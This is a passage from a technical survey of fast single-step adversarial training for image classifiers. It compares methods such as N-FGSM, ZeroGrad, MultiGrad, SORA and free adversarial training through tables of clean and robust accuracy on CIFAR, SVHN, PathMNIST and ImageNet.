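The noise and the step have to increase together. The table gives results from de Jorge and colleagues for unclipped training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. By the same reasoning as above, the mean size equals α when the noise is no larger than the step, and (k² + α²)/(2k) otherwise.

| Noise k | Step α | Mean size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | ε | ε | 81.54% | 47.93% |
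| ε | ε | ε | 81.57% | 48.16% |
| 2ε | ε | 1.25ε | 80.58% | 48.12% |
| 0.5ε | 1.25ε | 1.25ε | 82.81% | 0.00% |
| ε | 1.25ε | 1.25ε | 77.32% | 49.68% |
| 2ε | 1.25ε | 1.39ε | 76.49% | 49.77% |

Noise of half the budget prevented collapse with a step of ε but not with one of 1.25ε. With noise of ε, training worked with a step of 1.25ε but collapsed with one of 1.5ε. Without noise, training collapsed at this budget even with steps longer than ε. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave nearly identical results, so the shape of the distribution seems unimportant.

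### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought the noise helps by making the training examples more varied. Plain FGSM moves each pixel up or down by exactly ε, so the network may learn to resist only perturbations of that size. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful perturbations tended to lie between the original image and the edge of the budget.

Their MNIST experiments support this view. With a step of ε/2, the narrow noise that Tramèr and colleagues used gave 34.58% robust accuracy on average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Noise drawn from the whole budget raised the average to 72.92%. The perturbations have about the same mean size in both cases (0.50ε and 0.56ε), so size can hardly explain the difference.

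Andriushchenko and Flammarion rejected the variety explanation because PGD-10 training worked just as well when every perturbation ended at a corner of the budget. This shows that varied examples are unnecessary when the attack is good, though they might still help when it is poor.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps because it makes perturbations smaller, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. If so, shortening the FGSM step should work as well. At a budget of 8/255, plain FGSM scored 45.35% with a step of 7/255 and 36.35% with a full step, while FGSM with the random start scored 45.60%. All three runs used early stopping, so these scores alone can't show that the shorter step prevents a collapse. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that FGSM with shorter steps kept its robustness without early stopping, and *Revisiting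 and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports no collapse with a step of 4/255.

Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation, though. In the N-FGSM table, noise of 0.5ε and noise of ε give the same mean size at a step of 1.25ε, but the run with 0.5ε collapsed and the run with ε reached 49.68%. With a step of ε, noise of 0.5ε kept training stable, while plain FGSM collapses at the same mean size. De Jorge and colleagues similarly note that N-FGSM's perturbations are about 1.5 times as large as FGSM's by root mean square. Adding noise therefore seems to be another way to avoid a collapse, besides shrinking the perturbation.

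Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, see the noise as a way of smoothing the attack's objective. Instead of the loss at one point, consider its average over a small neighbourhood:

$$L_k(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim U[-k,k]^d}\;L(\theta,\,x+\delta+z,\,y)$$

Averaging the loss over random noise makes it smoother, and smoother functions allow longer steps in optimisation theory. The gradient at one noisy point is a random sample of the averaged loss's gradient, so random-start FGSM amounts to a single step on the smoothed loss. Chen and colleagues argue that smoothness also accounts for the size explanation, since a nearly linear loss is also smooth.

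Their direct evidence is weaker than their argument. They tracked how much each attack raised the loss during training and found that FGSM without a random start eventually lowered it. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that FGSM was nearly as strong as PGD until the collapse, so the attack's failure may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

The N-FGSM results fit the smoothing account better than the other two accounts because a longer step needed more noise, as the smoothing account predicts. Chen and colleagues had considered using more noise but ruled it out because it would push training images past the budget, which N-FGSM allows.

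It is less clear what the noise smooths. Chen and colleagues say it smooths the objective that the attack maximises, while de Jorge and colleagues suspect that training on noisy images makes the network's own loss surface more linear. The surfaces they plotted after N-FGSM training were close to linear. The collapse at a clipped step of 2ε also supports de Jorge and colleagues' explanation. With that step, the gradient still comes from a random point, but clipping moves every pixel to the edge of the allowed range, so the size of the perturbation no longer varies randomly. This evidence isn't conclusive, because 2ε is also a very long step, which could itself cause the collapse.

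### Smoothing without leaving the budget

Chen and colleagues' own method, Backward Smoothing, gets more smoothing from a starting point within the perturbation budget. Random pixel noise barely changes a network's output, so they instead add a small random vector to the class scores, search for a perturbation within the budget that produces roughly the altered scores, and start the attack from that perturbation.

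Chen and colleagues combine this start with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that minimises the loss on clean images plus a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, multi-step TRADES reached 52.74% robust accuracy, while a single step from ordinary random noise reached only 46.98%. They report that Backward Smoothing gets about the same robustness as the original TRADES in roughly a third of the time. Each update takes more computation than in random-start FGSM because the method has to search for the starting point.

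Chen and colleagues also wanted more stability. In ten runs of random-start FGSM with a step of 10/255, the best scored 46.30% and the average was 42.11%. They attribute the lower average to many failed runs. None of the runs can have scored zero, because the average would then have been below 41.7% even if the other nine had matched the best. Even so, one good run is weak evidence that the next will be as good.

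### What the settings cost, and where they fail

A longer step raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and the tradeoff worsens as the step grows. In N-FGSM training at 8/255, lengthening the step from 6/255 to 8/255 raised robust accuracy from 44.44% to 48.12% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.49% to 80.58%. Lengthening it again to 10/255 lowered clean accuracy by another 4.1 points and raised robust accuracy by only 1.7 points.

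With a step of ε, raising the noise from half the perturbation budget to twice the budget lowered clean accuracy by only one point and barely changed robustness. The noise is useful because it prevents a collapse.

Clipping preserves clean accuracy by weakening the attack. With noise and step size both equal to ε, the clipped version of Wong and colleagues had 85.32% clean and 44.01% robust accuracy, while the unclipped version of de Jorge and colleagues had 81.57% and 48.16%. These figures come from different papers, but both used the same kind of network and test attack. N-FGSM also has almost the same clean accuracy at 8/255 as PGD-10 training (80.58% against 80.71%), so the random-start recipe's higher clean accuracy partly reflects weaker training.

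As the perturbation budget grows, the random-start method fails abruptly, while N-FGSM gradually falls behind PGD. De Jorge and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 variant on three datasets, including CIFAR-100, and tested each network at the same budget it was trained with.

| Dataset and budget | Random start, step 1.25ε | N-FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.08% | 48.12% | 51.33% |
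| CIFAR-10, 10/255 | 0.00% | 41.56% | 45.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.00% | 27.67% | 32.22% |
| CIFAR-100, 6/255 | 30.82% | 32.06% | 33.65% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 0.01% | 26.46% | 28.55% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 0.00% | 14.34% | 16.59% |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 71.28% | 72.53% | 74.76% |
| SVHN, 6/255 | 0.11% | 58.42% | 63.90% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.00% | 26.13% | 37.65% |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion put the limit of the random-start recipe on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget between 9/255 and 10/255, compared with 6/255 for plain FGSM. The usual budget of 8/255 is just below that limit, but changing the network can be enough to make the recipe collapse there, as it did when de Jorge and colleagues switched to a wide residual network.

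On CIFAR-10, training with two attack steps (PGD-2) scored 49.58% at 8/255, slightly better than N-FGSM. At 14/255, however, PGD-2 averaged 22.89% and varied widely between runs, while N-FGSM averaged 32.11% with little variation. N-FGSM still scored 44.36% at 8/255 and 19.00% at 16/255 under AutoAttack, so its robustness isn't just an artefact of testing with PGD. It matched or beat GradAlign in most of these tests with about a third of the compute.

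On ImageNet the difference was smaller. At 6/255, N-FGSM scored 17.12%, the random-start recipe 16.49% and plain FGSM 0.08%. De Jorge and colleagues used a shorter N-FGSM step than their default, and a learning-rate schedule that helped only N-FGSM.

N-FGSM's default settings need changing at some large perturbation budgets. On SVHN at 12/255, it needed noise of 3ε. The wide network needed noise of 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and a shorter step on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255. The smaller network trained with N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 still avoided collapse at 24/255, but it correctly classified only 40.16% of clean images and 15.3% of attacked ones.

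## Building a better perturbation from one gradient

Random-start FGSM and N-FGSM, the variant with more noise and no clipping, compute one gradient and move every pixel by the same step size. PGD can move some pixels farther than others. For example, if it starts from the original image and takes four steps of ε/4, each pixel can end at one of five values.

| Steps up | Steps down | Final change |
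|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | ε |
| 3 | 1 | ε/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −ε/2 |
| 0 | 4 | −ε |

FGSM from the same start can reach only the top and bottom rows. More PGD steps add more possible values, and a random start shifts those values by a different amount at each pixel.

*Efficient Adversarial Training via Imitating Iterative PGD Attack* starts from this difference. Its method, I-PGD-AT, computes one gradient and uses both the signs and the sizes of its entries to imitate the spread of values that PGD produces. The paper reports that the method is more robust than its baselines and that it delays catastrophic overfitting, which is a weaker claim than preventing it.

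The size of a pixel's gradient is a reasonable clue to where PGD will leave that pixel. A pixel ends short of the edge only if its gradient changed sign along the way, and small gradients tend to change sign first. But size doesn't measure the curvature for a particular pixel. An intermediate value can also mean that PGD ran out of steps, as it did after four steps in the two-pixel example.

### What one gradient can and can't fix

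The two-pixel example has a budget of 1, a gradient of (1, 0.2) and a gain in loss of δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ − cδ₁δ₂, where c is the curvature. The original version used c = 0.5. The table compares several perturbations at c = 0, c = 0.5 and c = 1.2. At c = 1.2, training has curved the loss enough that the FGSM perturbation no longer increases it.

| Perturbation | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
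| Full sign step | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Sign step at its best length within the budget | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Weak pixel moved by only 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Weak pixel left alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True maximum | 1.20 | 1.30 | 2.00 |

Shortening the sign step helps only when c exceeds 0.6, and even at 1.2 it recovers much less than leaving the weak pixel unchanged. None of the adjustments reaches the maximum at c = 0.5 or 1.2, because that would require moving the weak pixel against its gradient, and the gradient at the original image provides no basis for doing so.

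Leaving a pixel unchanged avoids the risk of moving it the wrong way, but it loses 0.2 of the possible gain when there is no curvature. Uncertainty about the sign doesn't justify that loss. If the movement of the other pixels changes a weak pixel's gradient by a random amount that averages zero, the full step is still the best choice on average, because it's right more often than it's wrong. Leaving the pixel unchanged helps on average only if the curvature tends to work against the sign step, which is the kind of curvature that FGSM training encourages.

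### Dropping weak or inconsistent pixels

Golgooni and colleagues' ZeroGrad sets the weakest gradient entries to zero before taking the sign. Teymourian and colleagues retested it with the usual settings, in which the attack starts from random noise within the budget ε, zeroes the smallest 35% of entries on CIFAR-10 or 45% on CIFAR-100, and takes a step of 2ε. If the code then clips the result to the budget, the pixels with zeroed entries keep their random starting values and all the others end at the edge of the budget. With 35% of entries zeroed, the mean size of the perturbation is then 0.825ε.

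Wong and colleagues' random-start training collapsed with the same step of 2ε, so dropping pixels seems to make a step of that length usable. But it also leaves a third of the pixels at random values, and noise alone can prevent a collapse, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Teymourian and colleagues explain ZeroGrad with the same quadratic model as the two-pixel example, in which adverse curvature can outweigh a weak pixel's small contribution. Their derivation then pairs each pixel's gradient with one eigenvalue of the Hessian. This step is unjustified because eigenvalues belong to directions that usually mix many pixels. In the example, the whole curvature loss lies along the diagonal, where both pixels move together, so there is no algebraic reason to assign it to the weak pixel.

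ZeroGrad needs a cutoff that suits the network and the data. MultiGrad, from the same researchers, doesn't use a cutoff. Instead, it makes N copies of the batch (usually N = 3), gives each its own random start, and changes a pixel only if its gradient has the same sign in every copy.

In the two-pixel example, the strong pixel always passes this test. The weak pixel's gradient is positive for 70% of random starts, so three copies agree 37% of the time. In the other 63% of cases, MultiGrad leaves the pixel at its starting value. With a step of 2 and clipping, the average gain is 0.91. A random-start sign step of the same length averages 0.88, because it moves the weak pixel the right way in 30% of cases.

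MultiGrad is only loosely a one-gradient attack, because its attack pass processes three copies of each image in parallel. Teymourian and colleagues count this as one pass, which gives two passes per update, the same as for FGSM. Counted in ordinary batches, an update takes four passes, as many as training with three PGD steps. The attack also uses about three times the memory.

Their retest used the same settings for every network. The networks below are PreActResNet-18 (the ResNet-18 variant from earlier comparisons), the much wider WideResNet-28-10, and SENet-18 (a ResNet-18 that learns to reweight its channels). All figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

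| Dataset and network | Random start | ZeroGrad | MultiGrad | PGD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 42.48% | 43.05% | 43.33% | 42.30% |
| CIFAR-10, SENet-18 | 27.49% | 14.32% | 43.61% | 42.72% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 43.85% | 42.69% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 0.00% | 20.81% | 21.45% | 20.72% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.00% | 0.09% | 23.08% | 22.29% |

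ZeroGrad works on the smaller network on CIFAR-100 but fails on the wide one. Its 14.32% on SENet-18 has a standard deviation of 20.26 points, which is what three runs would give if one scored about 43% and the other two collapsed. MultiGrad avoided collapse in every row, but it too collapsed when Teymourian and colleagues raised the budget to 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

MultiGrad's lead over PGD-2 is less impressive because the PGD-2 baseline is weak. It takes two steps of 4/255 from a random start, so a pixel that starts at the wrong edge of the budget can only get back to its original value. This version scored 46.86% under a ten-step attack, while De Jorge and colleagues' PGD-2 training scored 49.58% on the same kind of network under a harder 50-step attack.

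### Trying several lengths

Other methods keep the sign direction at every pixel but change the size of the step. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, argue that the perturbation's fixed length causes the collapse, not its direction.

They followed random-start training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at 8/255 and examined the collapse in the 71st epoch. As accuracy under seven-step PGD fell, the average size of the PGD perturbations fell too, so smaller changes were enough to fool the network. The input gradient grew to about 35 times its earlier size. When they plotted the loss along the attack direction, they found images that the network classified correctly in their original form and after the full step, but misclassified somewhere in between. They call this decision boundary distortion.

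Distortion is the share of images, among those the network gets right at both ends of the step, that it gets wrong at one or more of 100 points tested along the way. Distortion appeared in the 22nd epoch, when robustness to PGD first dropped. Around the 45th epoch, distortion disappeared and robustness came back. Distortion returned after about the 72nd epoch, and the network never recovered. PGD-2 training never showed distortion.

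Distortion and the collapse are closely linked in time, but that doesn't show that a fixed perturbation length is the cause. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that PGD-10 training works well even when every pixel ends exactly ε from its original value. A fixed length seems to do harm only when the direction comes from a gradient that the network has learned to make useless.

Kim and colleagues' remedy, which benchmarks list as SSAT, tests c evenly spaced points along the step and trains on the nearest one that the network misclassifies:

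$$k^{*}=\min\{k\in[0,1]:\ f(x+k\delta)\neq y\}$$

If the network classifies every tested point correctly, training uses the full step. If it misclassifies the starting image, k* is zero and the attack adds nothing. Training corrects a misclassified region in the middle of the step once one of the tested points falls inside it. However, the nearest misclassified point often doesn't have the highest loss. An image first misclassified at 40% of the step gets a 40% perturbation even if the loss keeps rising to the end, so the method can train on weaker examples than FGSM does when FGSM is working properly.

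The extra tests need only forward runs. If we count one forward run as one unit of work, FGSM training takes 5 units, PGD-2 takes 7, and this method takes 5 + c, where c is the number of test points. With only two test points, it needs as much computation as PGD-2.

In Kim and colleagues' tracking experiment, the method avoided distortion and reached nearly 100% accuracy under PGD on the training batches, as PGD-2 and TRADES did. This is good evidence against a collapse, but accuracy on training batches is a weak measure of robustness on new images.

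### A different length for each image

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, set a length for each image without testing any points. They report that training on images with large gradients is more likely to cause catastrophic overfitting, and their method, ATAS, gives those images shorter steps. It keeps a running average s of each image's squared gradient norm, and uses the step

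$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma}{b+\sqrt{s}}$$

Teymourian and colleagues use the original work's settings, b = 0.01 and γ = 2bε. An image with almost no gradient gets a step of 2ε, one with a typical gradient norm of 0.01 gets ε, and one with a norm of 0.03 gets ε/2.

Kim and colleagues measured a surge in gradient size as the collapse began, which gives this rule some support, since ATAS would shorten its steps at that point. But a large gradient does not imply high curvature. If the loss were linear, a full step would be best however steep the slope. Doubling the loss everywhere would also double every gradient and shorten the ATAS steps, although the worst perturbation would stay the same.

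Cross-entropy gradients tend to be small on images the network classifies confidently and larger on hard ones, so ATAS probably attacks hard images gently and easy ones strongly. Teymourian and colleagues' results fit this. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, ATAS had 87.25% clean accuracy, the highest of any adversarial method they tried, but only 37.25% under AutoAttack, against 42.48% for the ordinary random start. Huang and colleagues, however, report higher robust accuracy for ATAS than for earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Teymourian and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' recommended CIFAR settings but a shared 30-epoch training recipe, which may account for part of the disagreement.

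ATAS also stores information about every training image, so its memory use grows with the dataset. Teymourian and colleagues couldn't run it with one RTX 4090 graphics card on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes.

*Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also sets a step size for each image. According to Teymourian and colleagues' summary, the step size depends on how similar the starting noise is to the gradient direction. If the similarity is a cosine, most values should be tiny, because independent noise in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image has a cosine of roughly ±0.02 with any fixed direction. A much larger value would suggest that the noise had changed the gradient, which happens when the loss is curved, so the similarity may carry some information that gradient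 size lacks.

*Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation* (Gong, 2023) replaces the adversarial loss with a partial sum of its Taylor series, and approximates the gradient of that loss as well. If the sum stops after the linear term, the method ignores curvature, as FGSM does. The quadratic term includes curvature but requires the Hessian, which is far too large to compute for an image, so a fast method has to measure curvature indirectly.

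### Overfitting to one length

SORA (Teymourian and colleagues, ICML 2026) estimates curvature from two gradients that single-step training already computes. It starts from the same kind of observation as Kim and colleagues' work. The table shows how accuracy on CIFAR-10 changes with the test budget for a collapsed FGSM-trained network and a SORA-trained one.

| Test budget | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | SORA-trained, under FGSM | SORA-trained, under PGD |
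|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 69.41% | 68.97% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 63.95% | 62.72% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 51.78% | 43.97% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.40% | 28.45% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 32.92% | 14.17% |

Against the collapsed network, an FGSM attack of size 5 is far weaker than one of size 3. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. The network lowers its loss in the narrow region that fixed-length attacks reach but leaves a bump of high loss closer to the image. They found the same loss pattern on several datasets. Training with a larger budget moved the protected region outwards, and a smaller budget made it narrower.

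The term is a little too precise, since the region is wide and doesn't necessarily peak at the training length. FGSM-trained networks averaged 69.65% under FGSM at 8/255, the budget used in training, well below the 91.33% in the table for 5/255.

### PertAlign

Each update in single-step adversarial training computes the input gradient g at the starting point. It then runs the network on the perturbed image and backpropagates almost to the input to update the weights. Backpropagating through one more layer gives g′, the input gradient at the perturbed image. PertAlign is the cosine between g and g′.

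Unlike gradient alignment, which uses a random nearby point, PertAlign measures how the gradient changes along the path of the attack, where curvature is usually higher, and needs no additional pass. In the two-pixel example with c = 0.5, the gradient changes from (1, 0.2) to (0.5, −0.3) over the full step, so PertAlign is 0.74.

Teymourian and colleagues relate it to the Hessian. For a short step of length α in the sign direction p,

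$$1-\text{PertAlign}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hp)_{\perp}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

where (Hp)⊥ is the part of Hp at right angles to the gradient. Curvature that only makes the gradient longer or shorter has no effect on the cosine. The approximation is good for short steps only. In the example it predicts 0.98 halfway along the step, where the true value is 0.97, but 0.93 at the end, where the true value is 0.74.

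PertAlign can give early warning of a collapse. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at about batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated about 50 batches later, roughly an eighth of an epoch with 128 images per batch. Gradient alignment provided an equally early warning but needed extra computation. In another run, PertAlign fell, recovered and fell again as the network lost its robustness, regained it and lost it for good. A training script could switch to PGD for a while when PertAlign drops. Teymourian and colleagues suggest this as a version of Li and colleagues' scheme that needs less computation, since the original relies on regular PGD tests.

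### Choosing the step from a quadratic

SORA's step rule also uses g and g′, but through a different ratio. In the quadratic model, a step of length α in the sign direction raises the loss by

$$\alpha\|g\|_1+\tfrac12\alpha^2\,p^{\top}Hp$$

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If the curvature pᵀHp is negative, the gain peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp. The new gradient is g′ = g + αHp, so multiplying by p gives αpᵀHp = pᵀg′ − ‖g‖₁. Substituting this removes the Hessian:

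$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\alpha}{1-v},\qquad v=\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

The ratio v is the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. If v is 0, the step ended at the peak. If v is negative, the step went past the peak, and if it is 1 or more, the slope never decreased and the longest allowed step is best. In the two-pixel example, v is 0.2/1.2, or 0.17, and the formula gives 1.2, the same peak as before. But v doesn't show that the weak pixel moved the wrong way, because it only measures the slope along the chosen direction.

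Computing v for a batch requires g′, which arrives too late to change the attack on that batch. SORA therefore uses it for the next one:

1. Add uniform noise within the budget to the images and compute g there.
2. For each colour value in each pixel, draw a random step between 0 and α*, and move by that amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip the result to valid pixel values, but not to the budget.
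4. Update the weights on these images and keep g′ from the same pass.
5. Set v to 95% of its old value plus 5% of the new ratio, and set α* for the next batch to 0.02/(1 − v), with a maximum of 2ε.

A step averaged over recent batches is probably good enough for the current batch, because the weights change little in one update and a collapse affects nearly all images at once.

The constant 0.02 is a bigger departure from the derivation. In the exact formula, the numerator is the length of the step that produced g′. Since 1 − v grows in proportion to that length, the length cancels and the result depends only on the loss. With a constant numerator, it doesn't cancel, so at the same curvature, longer steps on one batch lead to shorter steps on the next. Teymourian and colleagues say that the proof still holds if the constant is small enough, but the rule no longer computes the optimum. Instead,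 it acts as feedback, shortening the attack when the slope decreases and lengthening it when the loss becomes more linear.

At a budget of 8/255, the upper limit on SORA's step is 2ε whenever v is above 0.68, so SORA attacks at full strength unless the slope drops by about a third or more over the step. The average step is then ε, which combines with the starting noise to give a mean perturbation size of 1.08ε and a maximum of 3ε. N-FGSM has a mean of 1.25ε and the same maximum. With SORA at full strength, about one pixel in eight is perturbed in the opposite direction from the one its gradient indicates.

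### Which part of SORA matters

Teymourian and colleagues removed SORA's components one at a time on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Single-step training collapses more easily there than on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SORA | 84.69% | 45.56% |
| No random sampling of steps | 85.67% | 45.35% |
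| Step length clamped | 86.82% | 34.08% |
| No adaptive step length | 89.93% | 17.23% |

The adaptive length is essential on this dataset, but random sampling hardly matters, which counts against the paper's argument that varied perturbations prevent epsilon overfitting. The two-pixel example suggests one reason. If we draw each pixel's step from the original image independently between 0 and 2, the average gain is 0.7, the same as for a fixed step of 1, so the random lengths make the attack more varied but no stronger on average.

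On CIFAR-10, by contrast, α* stayed at its maximum in all but a few early batches, so the curvature estimate had almost no influence. The method then takes a noisy, unclipped sign step much like N-FGSM's, and the two should perform similarly.

### Results across datasets and networks

They do on all the networks Teymourian and colleagues tried with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. SORA used the same settings throughout, and N-FGSM used its recommended ones. The perturbation budget is 8/255, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

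| Dataset and network | SORA clean | SORA robust | N-FGSM clean | N-FGSM robust | PGD-10 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 79.90% | 43.83% | 79.05% | 43.95% | 46.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 79.68% | 43.97% | 78.91% | 43.96% | 46.46% |
| CIFAR-10, SENet-18 | 80.17% | 43.82% | 79.44% | 43.93% | 46.42% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 83.44% | 44.96% | 82.54% | 45.26% | 47.17% |
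| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 54.74% | 21.56% | 53.43% | 21.75% | 22.88% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.50% | 21.70% | 53.26% | 21.81% | 22.93% |
| CIFAR-100, SENet-18 | 53.61% | 21.76% | 52.30% | 21.55% | 22.40% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 58.58% | 23.77% | 57.28% | 23.74% | 25.20% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 45.30% | 15.38% | 44.66% | 15.77% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 45.83% | 15.72% | 45.19% | 15.68% | – |
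| Tiny-ImageNet, SENet-18 | 44.11% | 15.20% | 43.40% | 15.25% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 54.59% | 14.31% | 48.47% | 16.58% | – |
| ImageNet-100, PreActResNet-18 | 57.26% | 18.56% | 49.38% | 15.52% | – |
| PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 84.88% | 35.54% | 74.86% | 1.90% | – |

On the CIFAR datasets, the two methods' robust accuracies differ by at most 0.3 points, and SORA's clean accuracy is about one point higher. SORA's robust accuracy is lower than that of PGD-10 training, by 2.2 to 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 to 1.4 points on CIFAR-100. With the wide network on Tiny-ImageNet, SORA trails N-FGSM by 2.3 points under AutoAttack, which contradicts the paper's claim that SORA consistently matches or surpasses the best fast methods. Its clean accuracy there is six points higher than N-FGSM's.

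The trade-off is similar at larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, SORA had lower accuracy than N-FGSM under PGD-10 (27.12% versus 29.23%) but higher clean accuracy (67.66% versus 61.20%). At 12/255, their robust accuracies were almost equal, and SORA's clean accuracy was nearly three points higher.

SORA's largest advantage is on PathMNIST, where N-FGSM has almost no robustness. But Teymourian and colleagues chose two of SORA's settings, the constant 0.02 and the averaging rate, on PathMNIST, because CIFAR-10 was too easy for these settings to matter. The N-FGSM settings came from work on other datasets. When they halved N-FGSM's step, its accuracy on PathMNIST under PGD-10 rose from 18.84% to 37.08%, not far below SORA's 45.56%. The same change lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%, which partly supports their complaint that no single N-FGSM setting suits both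 datasets.

SORA is also sensitive to its settings on PathMNIST, where raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced its accuracy under PGD-10 to 19.90%. ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with full-size images, is a fairer test because neither method was tuned on it. SORA was three points more robust than N-FGSM there and almost eight points more accurate on clean images. Its step length also changed often during training, so the curvature estimate was in use, unlike on CIFAR-10.

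## Reusing gradients and perturbations from earlier in training

PGD computes new gradients each time it attacks an image and then discards the perturbation. But a training run processes every image dozens of times, and one update barely changes the weights, so a gradient or perturbation from slightly earlier may still be useful. Several methods therefore spread the steps of a multi-step attack over the course of training. This saves computation, but the attacks use information that is partly out of date.

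### Free adversarial training

As in SORA, the backward pass of a weight update can also supply the input gradient for very little extra work. *Adversarial Training for Free!* builds its method, free adversarial training, on this. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to the images and run one forward-backward pass, which gives both the weight gradient and the input gradient.
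2. Update the weights.
3. Move every entry of δ by ε in the direction of its input gradient's sign, and clip the result to the budget.
4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had m passes, then carry δ over to the next batch.

Each pass provides only one attack step, so the method needs the m replays to build up a stronger perturbation. To compensate for the replays, it divides the number of epochs by m, so if ordinary training takes 200 epochs, the method runs for 200/m.

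| Training | Epochs | Passes per batch in each epoch | Total passes per image | Weight updates per batch, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Free, m = 8 | 25 | 8 | 200 | 200 |
| PGD-7 | 200 | 8 | 1,600 | 200 |

The method needs extra memory only for one batch of perturbations. By the time the network trains on a perturbation, the gradient used for its last step is one weight update old, which should matter little. The first replay of each batch is a bigger weakness, because its perturbation was computed on different images.

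Because every step has the full length ε, a pixel's perturbation can only be −ε, 0 or ε, and moving from one extreme to the other takes two replays. In *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) object that such long steps search too little of the perturbation budget. They found that iterative attacks still fooled a network trained this way on MNIST. The objection is weaker on CIFAR-10, because perturbations at the corners alone were enough for PGD-10 training there.

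*Adversarial Training for Free!* tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network. The PGD-7 model is the one Mądry and colleagues published.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
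| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With eight replays, free training was slightly more robust than PGD-7 training and 6.9 times as fast, close to the eightfold difference in the number of passes. Its advantage in robustness was larger on CIFAR-100, where it reached 25.88% accuracy under PGD-20, against 22.76% for PGD-7 training, and also had higher clean accuracy.

Free training's advantage over PGD training mostly disappears when both get the same number of passes. In *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a PreActResNet-18 for 50 epochs with each method, without cutting the epochs for free training. Free training with eight replays reached 48.14% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, and PGD-7 training reached 49.03% in almost the same time. When both ran for only ten epochs, free training was ahead, 44.11% to 43.17%. It makes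 eight weight updates for each one in PGD-7 training, which probably helps most when training is short.

On ImageNet, free training of a ResNet-50 took less than 50 hours on four P100 graphics cards. At a budget of 2/255, four replays worked best, with 64.4% clean accuracy and 43.4% accuracy under PGD-50. Eight replays lowered these to 58.1% and 40.0%. The drawback of replaying a batch is that the network trains on each image on fewer separate occasions and may partly forget earlier batches while training on the current one.

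*Adversarial Training for Free!* also compared the method with PGD-2 training at 4/255. PGD-2 training took 3.5 times as long but reached 64.1% clean accuracy and 36.4% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 60.2% and 31.9% for free training. Free training of the much deeper ResNet-152 closed the gap, and by the paper's timings it would still take less time than PGD-2 training of the ResNet-50. However, the deeper network is slower to run once trained.

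### Adding replays as training goes on

Using a fixed number of replays may waste computation early in training, when the network is barely robust and a weak attack is enough. DEAT, a method by Wang and colleagues, starts with one pass per batch and adds replays later. Each batch starts from a fresh, small perturbation, so the first epoch is close to ordinary training.

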